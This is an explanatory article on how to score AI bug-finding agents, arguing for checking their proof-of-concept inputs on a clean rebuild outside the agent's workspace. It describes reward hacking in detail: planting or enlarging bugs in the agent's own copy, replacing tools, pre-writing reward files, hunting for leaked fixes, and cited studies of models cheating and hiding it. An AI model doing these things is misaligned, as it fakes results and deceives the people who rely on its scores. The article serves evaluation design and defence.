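# Scoring bug-finding agents in a clean rebuild separate from their workspace

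## How a crash becomes a reward, and where it can be scored

An AI agent for finding software bugs is a language model that repeatedly reads source code, runs commands and uses the output to decide what to try next. Developers train and test such agents on programs that contain bugs, and they need an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. They usually run the program on a file the agent made and check whether it crashes. This test is easy to run and needs no expert review. But developers have to choose which copy of the program to test, because the agent may have edited and recompiled its own copy, and those edits can cause a crash.

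### A bug and the file that shows it

Most of the bugs at issue are memory-safety bugs, in which a program, typically written in C or C++, reads or writes outside the block of memory it allocated, or keeps using a block after freeing it. MITRE's *CWE-122*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes one common kind, the heap-based buffer overflow. The program writes past the end of a buffer on the heap, the pool from which it requests memory while running. This usually crashes the program, but in worse cases an attacker overwrites a function pointer and makes the program run code the attacker chose.

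Take a small image parser, invented for illustration:

```c
#include "image.h"
int parse_image(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size < 5 || memcmp(data, "IMG1", 4)) return -1;
    size_t len = data[4];            /* one byte: 0 to 255 */
    if (size - 5 < len) return -1;   /* is the file long enough? */
    char *buf = malloc(64);
    memcpy(buf, data + 5, len);      /* nothing checks len <= 64 */
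    int result = decode(buf, len);
    free(buf);
    return result;
}
```

The parser looks for a four-byte signature, reads a length from the fifth byte, and copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. It checks that the file is long enough but not that the buffer can hold the data. A file with the signature, a length byte of 200, and any 200 bytes after that passes both the signature and length checks, and the copy on line 7 writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer.

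That 205-byte file is a proof-of-concept input, or PoC, which is a file or short program that makes the target (the program under examination) show the bug. Google calls the same thing a "reproducer" or "testcase" in OSS-Fuzz, its service for continuously testing open-source software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents built from 1,507 historical OSS-Fuzz bugs. Its median PoC is 259 bytes long, though the largest reaches a megabyte. The median codebase, by contrast, has 387,491 lines in 1,117 files, and the agent has to work out which bytes will make execution reach the faulty line from the program's entry point.

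An ordinary build of the parser might survive the file. The stray bytes land on whatever lies next in memory, and the program may carry on, or fail much later in some unrelated function. So testers compile the target with a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program at the moment it misuses memory. The best known is AddressSanitizer. As Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) explains, it places forbidden strips called redzones between objects in memory and keeps a separate record, the shadow memory, of information about the program's memory. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual from the compiler project that maintains the tool, puts the typical slowdown at a factor of two. On the first error the program prints a report and exits with a non-zero code. For the 205-byte file the report would look roughly like this, with the addresses left out:

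```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 200 thread T0
    #0 in __asan_memcpy
    #1 in parse_image image.c:7
    #2 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput
located 0 bytes after 64-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in parse_image image.c:6
```

The report gives the kind of error, the chain of function calls that led to it, and the place where the program allocated the buffer. A one-byte overflow is enough to trigger it. A test case in LLVM's own code writes one byte just past the end of a 42-byte block and checks for a report of this form. In the image parser, any length from 65 to 255 will therefore trigger a report, provided the file holds that many bytes.

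LLVM's manual states that AddressSanitizer raises no false alarms, which is a large part of its appeal for scoring. However, MITRE cautions that tools of this kind report the error condition and not the original mistake. The report above points to line 7 of `image.c`, but it doesn't show whether the parser's author forgot the length check or somebody deleted it ten minutes ago.

A library parser has no `main` function, so testing it requires a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds an input file to the part of the target under test. In LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used tool that runs a program on mutated inputs, the tester writes one function that accepts an array of bytes and passes them to the code of interest. For the image parser, that function only calls `parse_image`. The resulting binary generates new inputs indefinitely when started on a directory. It can also be started on a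 list of individual files, in which case it runs those files without fuzzing. This second mode can be used to replay a PoC, that is, to run it again somewhere else.

Docker's *What is an image?* defines a container image as a standardized package of all the files, binaries, libraries and configuration needed to run a container. A container is an isolated process with its own view of the file system. In Google's OSS-Fuzz, each project supplies a Dockerfile, which defines the environment, and a script named `build.sh`, which compiles the target inside it. Below, "build scripts" mostly means these two files. Images are immutable, so if an agent rewrites `image.c` in its own container, a second container started from the same image still has the parser with its original bug. An operator can use the image digest, a hash that identifies the exact image, to confirm that today's scoring uses the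 same image as yesterday's.

### From report to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and an update shifts the model towards whatever preceded the high scores. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) points out that this suits bug finding, which involves a long series of decisions where success comes late and rarely. The review also cautions that the reward often comes from labelled data, sanitizer output or fuzzing results, so somebody still has to supply a trustworthy label, though it enters the process at a different point.

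In its simplest form, the reward for the image parser is 1 if the agent's file produces a heap-buffer-overflow report and 0 otherwise. The rule that decides this is called the crash oracle. Practical oracles require more than a crash. The one in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of Xiaomi models, requires the crash's type and location to match a known bug.

In the same report, each training step uses 1,568 tasks and makes 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all. Cybersecurity tasks make up 4% of the mix, or about 60 tasks and 1,000 attempts per step. Nobody will read those attempts by hand before the update, so the automatic check has to be right without human help.

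The update compares the attempts at one task with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$ and the average over the group is $\bar{R}$, its advantage is, in the simplest version,

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

and training makes the steps of an attempt more probable when $A_i$ is positive and less probable when it is negative, in proportion to its size. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the image parser submit a valid file. The average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Now let one of the other attempts take a shortcut. Its agent inserts an out-of-bounds write at the top of `parse_image` in its own copy, recompiles, and submits an empty file, and the check runs in that copy. Five attempts now earn a reward, the average is 0.3125, and all five get +0.6875. The formula contains nothing about how an attempt came by its reward, so the update strengthens the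 planted bug exactly as much as the four real discoveries.

Hard tasks make this worse, because the shortcut earns the largest advantage when the agent cannot yet solve the task. When all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Xiaomi's training system filters out such groups, along with those in which every attempt succeeds. But if one attempt is rewarded for a planted bug and the other 15 fail, the average reward is 0.0625 and the cheating attempt's advantage is +0.9375. The group then stays in the batch and trains the model only to plant bugs.

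Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. It makes a benchmark score wrong, and in training it can become a habit. *MiMo-V2.6* likewise says that training can reinforce this behaviour in coding agents and raise their scores without improving their skill.

### Where the input runs

Let $T$ be the target as its developers published it, $x$ the PoC, and $C(T, x)$ the crash oracle's verdict from running $T$ on $x$. The designers of a training environment or benchmark can arrange the scoring in three ways that differ in which of these the agent controls.

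The simplest option is to score in the agent's own workspace, the container in which it reads, edits, compiles and runs whatever it likes. When the agent says it is finished, a script runs the fuzzing harness there and looks for a report. The reward is $C(T', x)$, where $T'$ is the program in the container at that point. The agent chooses both arguments, and if it can also modify the script or its log file, it can influence $C$ too. The advantage is that there is only one container and one build, so an honest PoC that worked a minute ago will almost certainly work again. However, there is evidence that capable agents do exploit this access. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of web vulnerabilities, describes an agent that injected a file containing the flaw it then reported.

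A submission-only interface lets the agent read material and send inputs to be run, but gives it no built target of its own to change or debug. The agent therefore controls only $x$ in the reward $C(T, x)$. Wang and colleagues set up CyberGym this way. Their agent receives the source code and a description of the bug, while the compiled target sits in a separate container. The agent sends a PoC there through a script, gets back the exit code and command-line output, and tries again. For the image parser, it could read line 7, write the 205-byte file and see the report above, but it could not pause the program at `memcpy` and look at the value of `len`.

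In the remaining arrangement, the agent keeps its free workspace and the operators score elsewhere. The agent can add print statements to the parser, run it under a debugger, or even rewrite it, but only the submission is scored. The submission is everything that passes from the workspace to the scorer, ideally just the file. The scorer consists of a separate, disposable sandbox and the trusted code that reads the result. The sandbox contains a clean rebuild, which is a copy of the target made from source and build scripts that the agent could never alter. This copy is compiled either for each scoring or once and then stored as an image. When the empty file from the planted-bug attempt is run there, the original `parse_image` finds no signature and returns −1, the program exits normally, and the reward is 0. The 205-byte file crashes the clean copy just as it crashed the agent's.

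Working systems already implement the scoring half of this design. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a study of agents that search for vulnerabilities, a server copies each submitted input into a fresh container with a memory limit, a time limit and no network access, then runs the sanitizer build on it. After the session, a separate verifier replays every saved proof of concept, and only those that crash again count towards the total.

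With a clean rebuild, the reward is again $C(T, x)$, as under the submission-only interface. A bug planted in the agent's own copy earns no reward under either. The choice between them therefore depends on how much an agent gains, before it submits, from having a program it can take apart, and what its operators risk by giving it one. Xiaomi's team gives the agent the full source and the compiled fuzzing harness, reasoning that human researchers also run a target under a debugger, inspect its memory and shape their inputs by what they see.

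### Submitting data instead of code

All this is possible because a bug finder's answer is about a program that existed before the agent started, whereas most programming tasks require the agent to submit code. For the image parser, the answer is 205 bytes that the target reads as data, and the scorer can discard everything else the agent touched without losing any of it. In the repair tasks of *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent submits a patch, and the grader applies it and runs tests, some of which must fail before the change and pass after it. Even in a clean copy of the project, the agent's code runs next to the tests and could in principle interfere with them, and the grader can't leave that code out because it is what's being graded. Bug finding doesn't always avoid this problem completely. The natural PoC for a JavaScript engine is a script, so the agent again submits a program, although it runs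 inside the target. A memory bug serious enough to let an attacker execute code can also, with enough skill, be used to turn a data file into instructions for the scoring machine. Still, a parser that reads a file gives an agent far less opportunity to interfere with scoring than a test suite that executes its patch.

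## How an agent can change its score when graded in its own workspace

That advantage disappears when the check runs in the agent's workspace, because the agent can rewrite nearly everything the check uses to get from source code to a score.

### What the agent can alter between source and score

A planted out-of-bounds write at the top of `parse_image` is a crude trick. A crash oracle that expects an overflow on line 7 would reject it, because the crash happens on the wrong line. A smaller edit gets past that oracle too. Suppose the agent changes one number on line 6 of its copy:

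```c
    char *buf = malloc(16);          /* was malloc(64) */
```

It recompiles and submits a 37-byte file containing the signature, a length byte of 32, and 32 bytes of data. In the published parser those 32 bytes fit easily into the 64-byte buffer. In the edited copy they run 16 bytes past the end, and AddressSanitizer prints something like this:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
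WRITE of size 32 thread T0
    #0 in __asan_memcpy
    #1 in parse_image image.c:7
    #2 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput
located 0 bytes after 16-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in parse_image image.c:6
```

The error type, function and line numbers are the same as for the genuine 205-byte PoC, and only the sizes differ. An oracle that compares the crash's type and location with a known bug, as the one in *MiMo-V2.6* does, would therefore accept the file. AddressSanitizer's report is also correct, because the program it monitored did overflow its buffer. But that program exists only in the agent's container, and the file is harmless to the parser everyone else uses.

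The agent can get the same crash without touching the source. Many C projects set buffer sizes and turn optional safety checks on or off with compiler flags. If the image parser's buffer size were set this way, the agent could shrink the buffer by changing a flag. `image.c` would still match the published file byte for byte, so a reviewer who compared only the source files would miss the change.

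The fuzzing harness can also cause the crash. It passes `parse_image` a pointer and a size. If the size is too large, a truncated file passes the length check on line 5 and `memcpy` reads past the end of the input. The report then names `parse_image`, although the caller is at fault. An agent can do this by accident. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional benchmark in which an agent writes a harness with its own buffer overflow and blames the resulting crash on the target. The grader only checks whether something crashed in the test environment, so the agent gets credit for a bug in its own code.

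All these changes affect the program that the check runs, $T'$ in the formula $C(T', x)$. The agent can also tamper with the verdict $C$. A checking script calls other programs, such as a shell or a Python interpreter, and in a shared container the agent may have replaced them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the SplitBench grading framework, describes a case in which an agent replaced a download utility. The test setup later called that utility, which installed a test runner that always reported success.

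The agent can also write the result itself. In FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, the agent and the verifier take turns in the same sandbox, and the benchmark reads the reward from a file there. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) that the agent can put a winning value in that file in advance, which becomes the score if the verifier's script stops early on an error. A crash check that searches a log for "heap-buffer-overflow" has a similar weakness, because any program can print that text.

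Restoring the files before the check doesn't fully solve this, because a process the agent left running could replace the target again after the script restores it, or alter the log before anyone reads it.

### Evidence from coding tasks

Wang and colleagues found the FrontierSWE flaw in an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent map how a benchmark computes its score, look for known kinds of flaw, and then write a working exploit. The exploit must start the benchmark through its official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run.

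Under those rules, BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real open-source projects, it did this with nine lines of code in a configuration file. The testing tool loads that file automatically, and the code changes each test result to a pass.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, but a few design decisions caused most of the damage. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent and grader shared an environment, that the grader trusted output the agent could have written, or both. The agent and grader are therefore in the same trust domain, so the grader cannot independently distinguish its own results from the agent's.

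The audit also tested whether patches help by having a second coding agent repair each benchmark against the exploit, then attacking it again with BenchJack. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but the success rate of new attacks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly vulnerable. The team calls such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". Three rounds of repair on the four better-designed benchmarks brought the attack success rate below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

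This is strong evidence of what a determined attacker can do, but it doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would attempt an attack. Also, none of the ten benchmarks scores crashes.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, looked at both the worst case and ordinary behaviour. Their agents edited small machine-learning projects to improve a test score, on three tasks (credit risk, image classification and the sentiment of sentences) and with two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen. The experiment varied two protections. One computed the score with untouched code from outside the workspace, and the other stopped the training code from reading the held-out test data. A scripted attacker then tried both routes in 120 runs per setting and model, with the same result for both models:

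| Protection | Tampering with the evaluator succeeded | Reading held-out data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score computed by outside code | 0% | 100% |
| Held-out data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection completely blocked one route but had no effect on the other. A clean rebuild has the same limit, because it stops an agent from faking a crash, but a PoC copied from a leaked answer would still pass.

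Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents told only to improve the metric. These agents edited the evaluation code in about half of the runs and never read the held-out data during training. Outside scoring eliminated successful tampering, though the median run took 25–31% longer. The figure of one half pools two agent set-ups with equal numbers of runs, so one set-up might have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. It also counts any change to the evaluation script as an attempt to tamper, whatever the reason.

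Much stronger models also look for shortcuts, even where none exist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight recent models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. The container had no network access, a read-only file system, and a git history without any later commits, so the agents had no official fix to find. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched for it anyway. The agents usually tried to solve the task themselves first and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later branches, then searched git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk.

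A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline and made essentially no such attempts. Its one flagged action was inspecting installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

Gui's definition is broad, since even listing the system's source directories can count towards the most severe category. The agents couldn't write to the file system, so the study measures their search for answers and can't show whether they would have tampered with a program. It does show that most of these models will leave the intended task when it gets hard.

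### Evidence from security tasks

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own evaluation logs and found a case closer to the edited parser. In one of its benchmarks, CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability on a remote server and gets a copy of the server's source code to study. Seven models from four developers edited that copy to make the target easier to exploit. CAISI presumes they were also trying to change the server. The edits never helped, because scoring depended on the remote server, which still ran the original code.

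CAISI is right to say "presumably", because an agent may disable a protection in its own copy for honest reasons, such as to see what lies behind it before working out how to get past it. With a separate target, the evaluators didn't need to know the agent's motive to get the score right.

Other shortcuts did work on the original server. Some agents knocked it offline with a flood of data instead of crashing it through a specific vulnerability, as the task required. Hamin and Edelman report in CAISI's overview of the findings that agents succeeded this way in at least 4.8% of the logs from the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench. On the centre's other benchmarks, the lower bound for each kind of successful cheating was between 0.1% and 0.3%.

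In *RECEIPT*, the study of web vulnerabilities, tampering did raise the agent's score. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, had to find cross-site scripting bugs, which let an attacker run a script in another user's browser. On 27 applications, a simple checker that only tested whether a script had run in the browser accepted 111 claims, of which 10 were real. The agent had often run commands on the server to change the database or files until the script appeared.

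That is a precision of 9%. When the same agent judged its own work, 5 of its 11 claims were real, or 45%. The automatic check led to more real discoveries, but its results were much less reliable than the agent's own judgment because the agent could now fabricate the evidence.

Resetting the application before each check cut the claims to 67, of which 13 were real. The remaining false claims relied on other tricks, such as injecting the script straight into the browser or acting with an administrator's privileges. After further restrictions, the agent made 14 claims, all of them real bugs.

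No agent in these cases altered a program to obtain a sanitizer crash, so the risk for crash-scored bug finding is an inference from coding and other security tasks. The inference seems safe to act on because the edit to the image parser takes a single line and the agent already edits and recompiles the code as part of its work.

### Why training makes it worse

A cheating rate of 0.1% would barely change a benchmark score, but in training it can be enough to make cheating more common. With roughly 1,000 cybersecurity attempts per step, as in *MiMo-V2.6*, the trainer would reward about one successful act of tampering per step, and each reward makes tampering more likely in the next step. The cheating rate doesn't grow this way during a benchmark because the model doesn't change between tasks.

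The choice of training tasks adds to the problem. Xiaomi's filter keeps only tasks the model solves some of the time, and in Gui's experiment, more models tended to try to game the grading on the tasks with the most variable rewards. Operators who filter this way therefore train most on the tasks where agents are most inclined to game the grading.

The damage is also harder to undo in training than in evaluation. An evaluator who discovers tampering can replay the saved inputs on a clean target and publish a corrected score, but a trained model keeps the habit. Gui argues that the searches in the locked-down container were a shortcut the models had learned in training environments where the answers did leak. Gui trained no models, so this remains an interpretation. It would explain why the models kept searching where there was nothing to find, and the behaviour of Opus 4.8 suggests that a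 model can be strong at coding without having the habit.

### Whether instructions, permissions or review would be enough

Forbidding tampering in the prompt takes less work than building and running a separate scorer, but it may not prevent tampering. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets a scope and explicit rules for each of its cyber tasks, and counts any step outside them as cheating. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. According to CyberScoop, AISI tested three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, records an agent that acknowledged a rule against modifying the tests and then wrote a new file into the test directory.

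Instructions have some effect. Gui cites audits in which agents used forbidden shortcuts less when the prompt named them. But if training still rewards planted bugs, each update works against the instruction. A good rule for bug finding is also hard to write. A ban on editing the source would rule out much ordinary debugging. If the rule instead banned submitting crashes that depend on an edit, an agent could break it by forgetting a change it made an hour earlier.

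File permissions are a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues recommend them in their BenchJack checklist when the agent and evaluator have to share an environment. An operator could keep a read-only build of the image parser in the container, under a different user account, and run the check on that build. This would stop the edit to line 6. But the check would still depend on tools, temporary files and running processes in a system where the agent has been working for hours, often with administrator rights. AgentBench, one of the ten audited benchmarks, ran a container with such rights and access to the controls of the host's container software, so a single malicious answer could have led to a takeover of the host machine.

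Protecting the workspace works least well against an agent trained to find security holes. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that cheating and competence draw on the same ability here, so the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target. An operator who protects the build, replaces the tools and clears out leftover processes has done most of the work of building a separate scorer, but still has to do the scoring on a machine the agent has used.

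Transcript review has an advantage over both because it can reveal kinds of cheating nobody had thought of, which is how CAISI found the edited server code. But it is slow and unreliable. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the centre had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave the job to language models with a scoring guide. People then checked the successful cases that the models flagged, but the models and the people may both have missed some cheating. AISI found that the models it tested often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Asking them afterwards didn't help much, because they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

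Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent made an edit. An agent that changes 64 to 16 might be planting a bug, or it might be making the overflow trigger on a shorter file while it debugs.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a more rigorous form of review to 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. They call a score misleading only if the records show that the benchmark left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. They measure the shortcut's effect by subtracting the score without it from the score with it on the same task. Where they could make that comparison, the shortcut had added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score. For a crash, the operator can get the comparison score by running the submitted file on the untouched target, and can use that score as the reward from the start.

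## Letting the agent only submit inputs: what it prevents and what it costs

When an operator scores the submitted file on an untouched target, the agent's edits to its own copy don't affect the score. A submission-only interface goes further by giving the agent no built copy to edit, so the operator has less to defend than with a container full of compilers and half-finished builds. But the agent loses the ordinary ways of finding out why an input failed, such as a debugger or a print statement, and there is limited evidence on how much this hinders it.

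### What the agent reads, sends and gets back

CyberGym is the best-documented case of letting the agent only submit inputs. Wang and colleagues drew its 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, including FFmpeg, OpenSSL and cURL. In Level 1, the standard version of a task, the agent gets a folder with the source code from just before the developers fixed the bug, a description of the bug, a README and a script named `submit.sh`. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and usually give the bug's type and approximate location.

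The other levels change only what the agent is given to read. At Level 0 it gets no description and has to find a bug by itself. Level 2 adds the sanitizer's report from a known PoC, and Level 3 also adds the developers' patch and the repaired source. With OpenHands, an open-source framework for running coding agents, GPT-4.1 solved more tasks when it had more to read: 3.5% at Level 0, 9.4% at Level 1, 13.1% at Level 2 and 17.1% at Level 3.

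The agent can make its PoC however it likes, for instance with a Python script, but it has to submit a single raw input file. It runs `submit.sh` with the path to that file, and the server that runs the target sends back an identifier for the submission along with the exit code and output. For the 205-byte file that overflows the image parser, the reply would look roughly like this:

```
{"exit_code": 1,
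 "output": "AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow...",
 "poc_id": "9a8f..."}
```

If nothing crashes, the exit code is 0 and the agent can try again until it runs out of steps, usually after 100. For the final score, the team also checks that the PoC no longer crashes the program after the developers' patch.

One published run shows an agent working this way. The bug was in the code that GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, uses to read MNG animation files. According to the description, the program failed to check that a chunk labelled LOOP held at least five bytes. GPT-4.1 searched the source for the function, studied a sample MNG file from the project's tests, and submitted a file with an empty LOOP chunk. The exit code was 0. GPT-4.1 then gave the chunk one byte of data, and AddressSanitizer reported a heap-buffer-overflow.

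The first file failed because the program skips empty chunks before it gets to the faulty read. An agent with a debugger could have seen this happen. This agent could tell from the server's reply only that nothing had crashed, so it had to reread the source or guess, though in this case it needed only one more try.

An agent that can only submit inputs may get too little feedback to test its suspicions. In a Level 0 run on the network analyser Wireshark, the agent suspected a bug in some code that decodes Swift symbol names, and submitted short files beginning with a dollar sign. Each time the exit code was 0, so the agent couldn't tell whether its files had reached the suspect code and done no harm, or had never got there. After more searching it found no evidence that Wireshark called the code, submitted ten megabytes of zeros, and gave up at step 69. With a built copy, the agent could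 have set a breakpoint on the suspect function and seen whether the files reached it.

### What the interface prevents

The edits to the image parser described earlier would not raise the score here, because `submit.sh` sends only the input file. The server's tools, logs and running processes are in other containers. The agent could rewrite `submit.sh` to report a crash every time, but this would not affect the score, which depends on what happens when the server runs the file.

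The agent can still attack the service that accepts its file and the target that reads it. An operator can isolate both from the agent, as in the port of Wang and colleagues' benchmark to Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations. The agent works in one container, the vulnerable and repaired programs each have their own, and a fourth container passes files between the agent and the programs. The agent's container shares a network only with this fourth container and has no internet access. To tamper with a run, the agent would have to break the fourth container with a malformed request or take over the target with its input.

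Separate containers don't prevent ordinary mistakes in the scoring code. An earlier version of the same port tested the wrong PoC. Its maintainers fixed the error in April 2026 and declared all results from previous versions invalid.

Most of the protection comes from running the input outside the agent's workspace, which an operator can do even if the agent also has a built target. Withholding the build adds two smaller benefits. The agent tests its files on the same program that the operator scores, so a PoC can't crash a slightly different local build and then fail in the scorer. The server also records every attempt, which can help uncover new bugs. Among the PoCs from their evaluation, Wang and colleagues found 759 that also crashed the patched programs, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. After manual analysis, the team counted nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.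 If the agents had tested their files only on private builds, the operators might never have seen most of them.

The machine that runs the submissions also needs about 10 terabytes of disk to hold the environments for all CyberGym tasks.

### Whether agents can compile the target anyway

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* criticises CyberGym for withholding the compiled program, and says that this restricts agents to source-only analysis. CyberGym does withhold the program, but the claim about source-only analysis is too strong, because an agent with the complete source can try to compile it, and some did.

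Wang and colleagues write that agents can build the program by following the codebase's instructions, then run it to test it. In one of their published runs, GPT-4.1 compiled a project with its `configure` script and Makefile, then used a Python library to create input files in the HDF5 data format. In another, an agent called EnIGMA began by trying to compile a local copy. Neither run produced a working PoC.

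CyberGym is therefore less strict than it is usually described. The agent isn't given a finished build, but nothing in the task stops it from making one. This doesn't make the score less reliable, but CyberGym results can't be assumed to show what agents achieve without a target to run, because some agents used part of their 100 steps to compile one. An agent's build may also lack the sanitizer or harness of the server's version, so a file that crashes one may not crash the other.

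It is unclear how often agents did this, though probably not very often with the models of 2025. The team lists the ten commands that GPT-4.1 used most in each of four agent frameworks. Apart from `submit.sh`, they are mostly commands for listing, searching, printing and editing files, and none of the lists includes a compiler or a debugger. But a build may need only two or three commands, and OpenHands averaged 178 per run, so an agent could compile the target in many runs without the compiler reaching the top ten.

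An operator who wants the agent to do nothing but submit inputs also has to remove its means of building software. The Inspect Evals port of Wang and colleagues' benchmark does this only in part. Its container includes some security tools but has no internet access, so the agent can't download and install a missing program mid-task, as the agent in the GraphicsMagick run did. GPT-4.1 still reproduced 11.6% of the bugs in the port, compared with 9.4% in the original paper. Losing internet access evidently didn't severely impair the model, but other parts of the set-up changed as well, so the two figures don't show how much it mattered.

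### How far agents have got through this interface

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, agents failed most of its tasks. In the first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, the best combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands, reproduced 11.9% of the bugs. The later conference version reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. GPT-5 reached 22.0% only with high reasoning effort, and got 7.7% with minimal effort.

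Those numbers are now out of date. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by depthfirst, a security company that wants the industry to move on to harder tests. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed seven models, with GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and the best open model, GLM-5.1, at 68.7%. The developers had reported all seven scores, and nobody had verified them.

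Scores more than quadrupled while the task supplied no binary, so even with a generous discount for self-reporting, the lack of a ready-made binary can't limit agents to reproducing a small share of known bugs. But the stronger models may have reached their scores partly by compiling the source themselves, which would make the scores evidence for the value of a built target. depthfirst also considers a difference between 90% and 95% hard to interpret. It found that some of the remaining failures came from constraints in the test set-up, mismatched crash traces, or descriptions that disagreed with the patch.

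Level 1 also supplies a description of the bug, so the agent can skip much of the exploration it would use a running program for. But agents have found new bugs through the same interface without a description. Wang and colleagues ran OpenHands at Level 0 on 1,748 programs from the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, and the team confirmed 22 of the underlying bugs as unique and previously unknown. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and found seven such bugs. These are few bugs for so many programs, but the projects were well tested and already covered by Google's fuzzing service.

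Allowing the agent only to submit inputs seems to limit it most when the inputs are long. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 55.3% of the bugs whose known PoC is shorter than 10 bytes, 22.9% of those between 10 and 100 bytes, and between 9.5% and 14.5% in each of the longer groups. Longer PoCs usually have more complicated formats, so the file has to pass more checks before it reaches the bug. An agent can find a five-byte file by trying variations, but when a 5,000-byte file fails at the third of twenty checks, an exit code of 0 gives the agent almost no information. A debugger would probably help most with these files, although the same models might struggle with them even then.

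### What feedback from the target is worth

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring lost feedback. Each agent gets the source of a real C or C++ program and one branch in it, meaning one outcome of a decision in the code. The agent has to write an input that makes the program take that branch, but the input doesn't have to cause a crash. For the image parser, the task might be to trigger the `return -1` on line 5, which requires a file with the right signature and a length byte larger than the amount of data after it.

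The benchmark has 60 such tasks from 16 programs. A fuzzer had already reached every branch, so a solution always exists, but the agent never sees it. In the "open-loop" mode, the agent writes one final file without feedback on any of its candidates. In the feedback mode, it can also query a verifier, which returns 2 if the input takes the branch and 1 if execution reaches the right function but not the branch. If execution doesn't reach the function, the verifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the known path the input followed.

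Shi and colleagues ran seven models in both modes, all in Claude Code, Anthropic's framework for coding agents, with up to 24 hours per task:

| Model | Solved without feedback (of 60) | Solved with feedback (of 60) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 | 33 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 21 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 25 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9 | 18 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 14 | 21.7 |
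| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 21 | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 | 21 | 26.7 |

The mean pass rate rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. Each model had only one trial per task, so the results for individual models are rough, and Qwen3.8-Max's gain was three tasks. But all seven models improved, which would be unlikely if feedback had no effect.

The model that did best without feedback gained the least from it. A model that reads code well enough may be able to work out by reading what a weaker one has to learn by trying. If so, a submission-only interface would hold models back less as they improve. One row is weak evidence for this, though, and GLM-5.2 solved about as many tasks as Kimi-K3 without feedback but gained half again as much from it.

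The results also show where the feedback helped. To pass, an input has to reach the right function and then satisfy the condition on the branch, so

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{reach}).$$

Without feedback the pass rate is 0.626 × 0.308 = 0.193, and with feedback it is 0.752 × 0.484 = 0.364. Improving only the first factor would have raised the pass rate to about 23%, and improving only the second would have raised it to about 30%. So more of the gain came from getting the details of the input right after the agent had found the right function. This fits the recorded runs, in which agents with feedback used the intermediate scores to revise their guesses, while some agents without it stopped at a near miss because they couldn't tell they were close.

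Extra reasoning partly made up for the lack of feedback. Without feedback, GLM-5.1 solved 6.7% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 18.3% at high effort. With feedback, it solved 25.0% even at low effort, and 38.3% at high effort.

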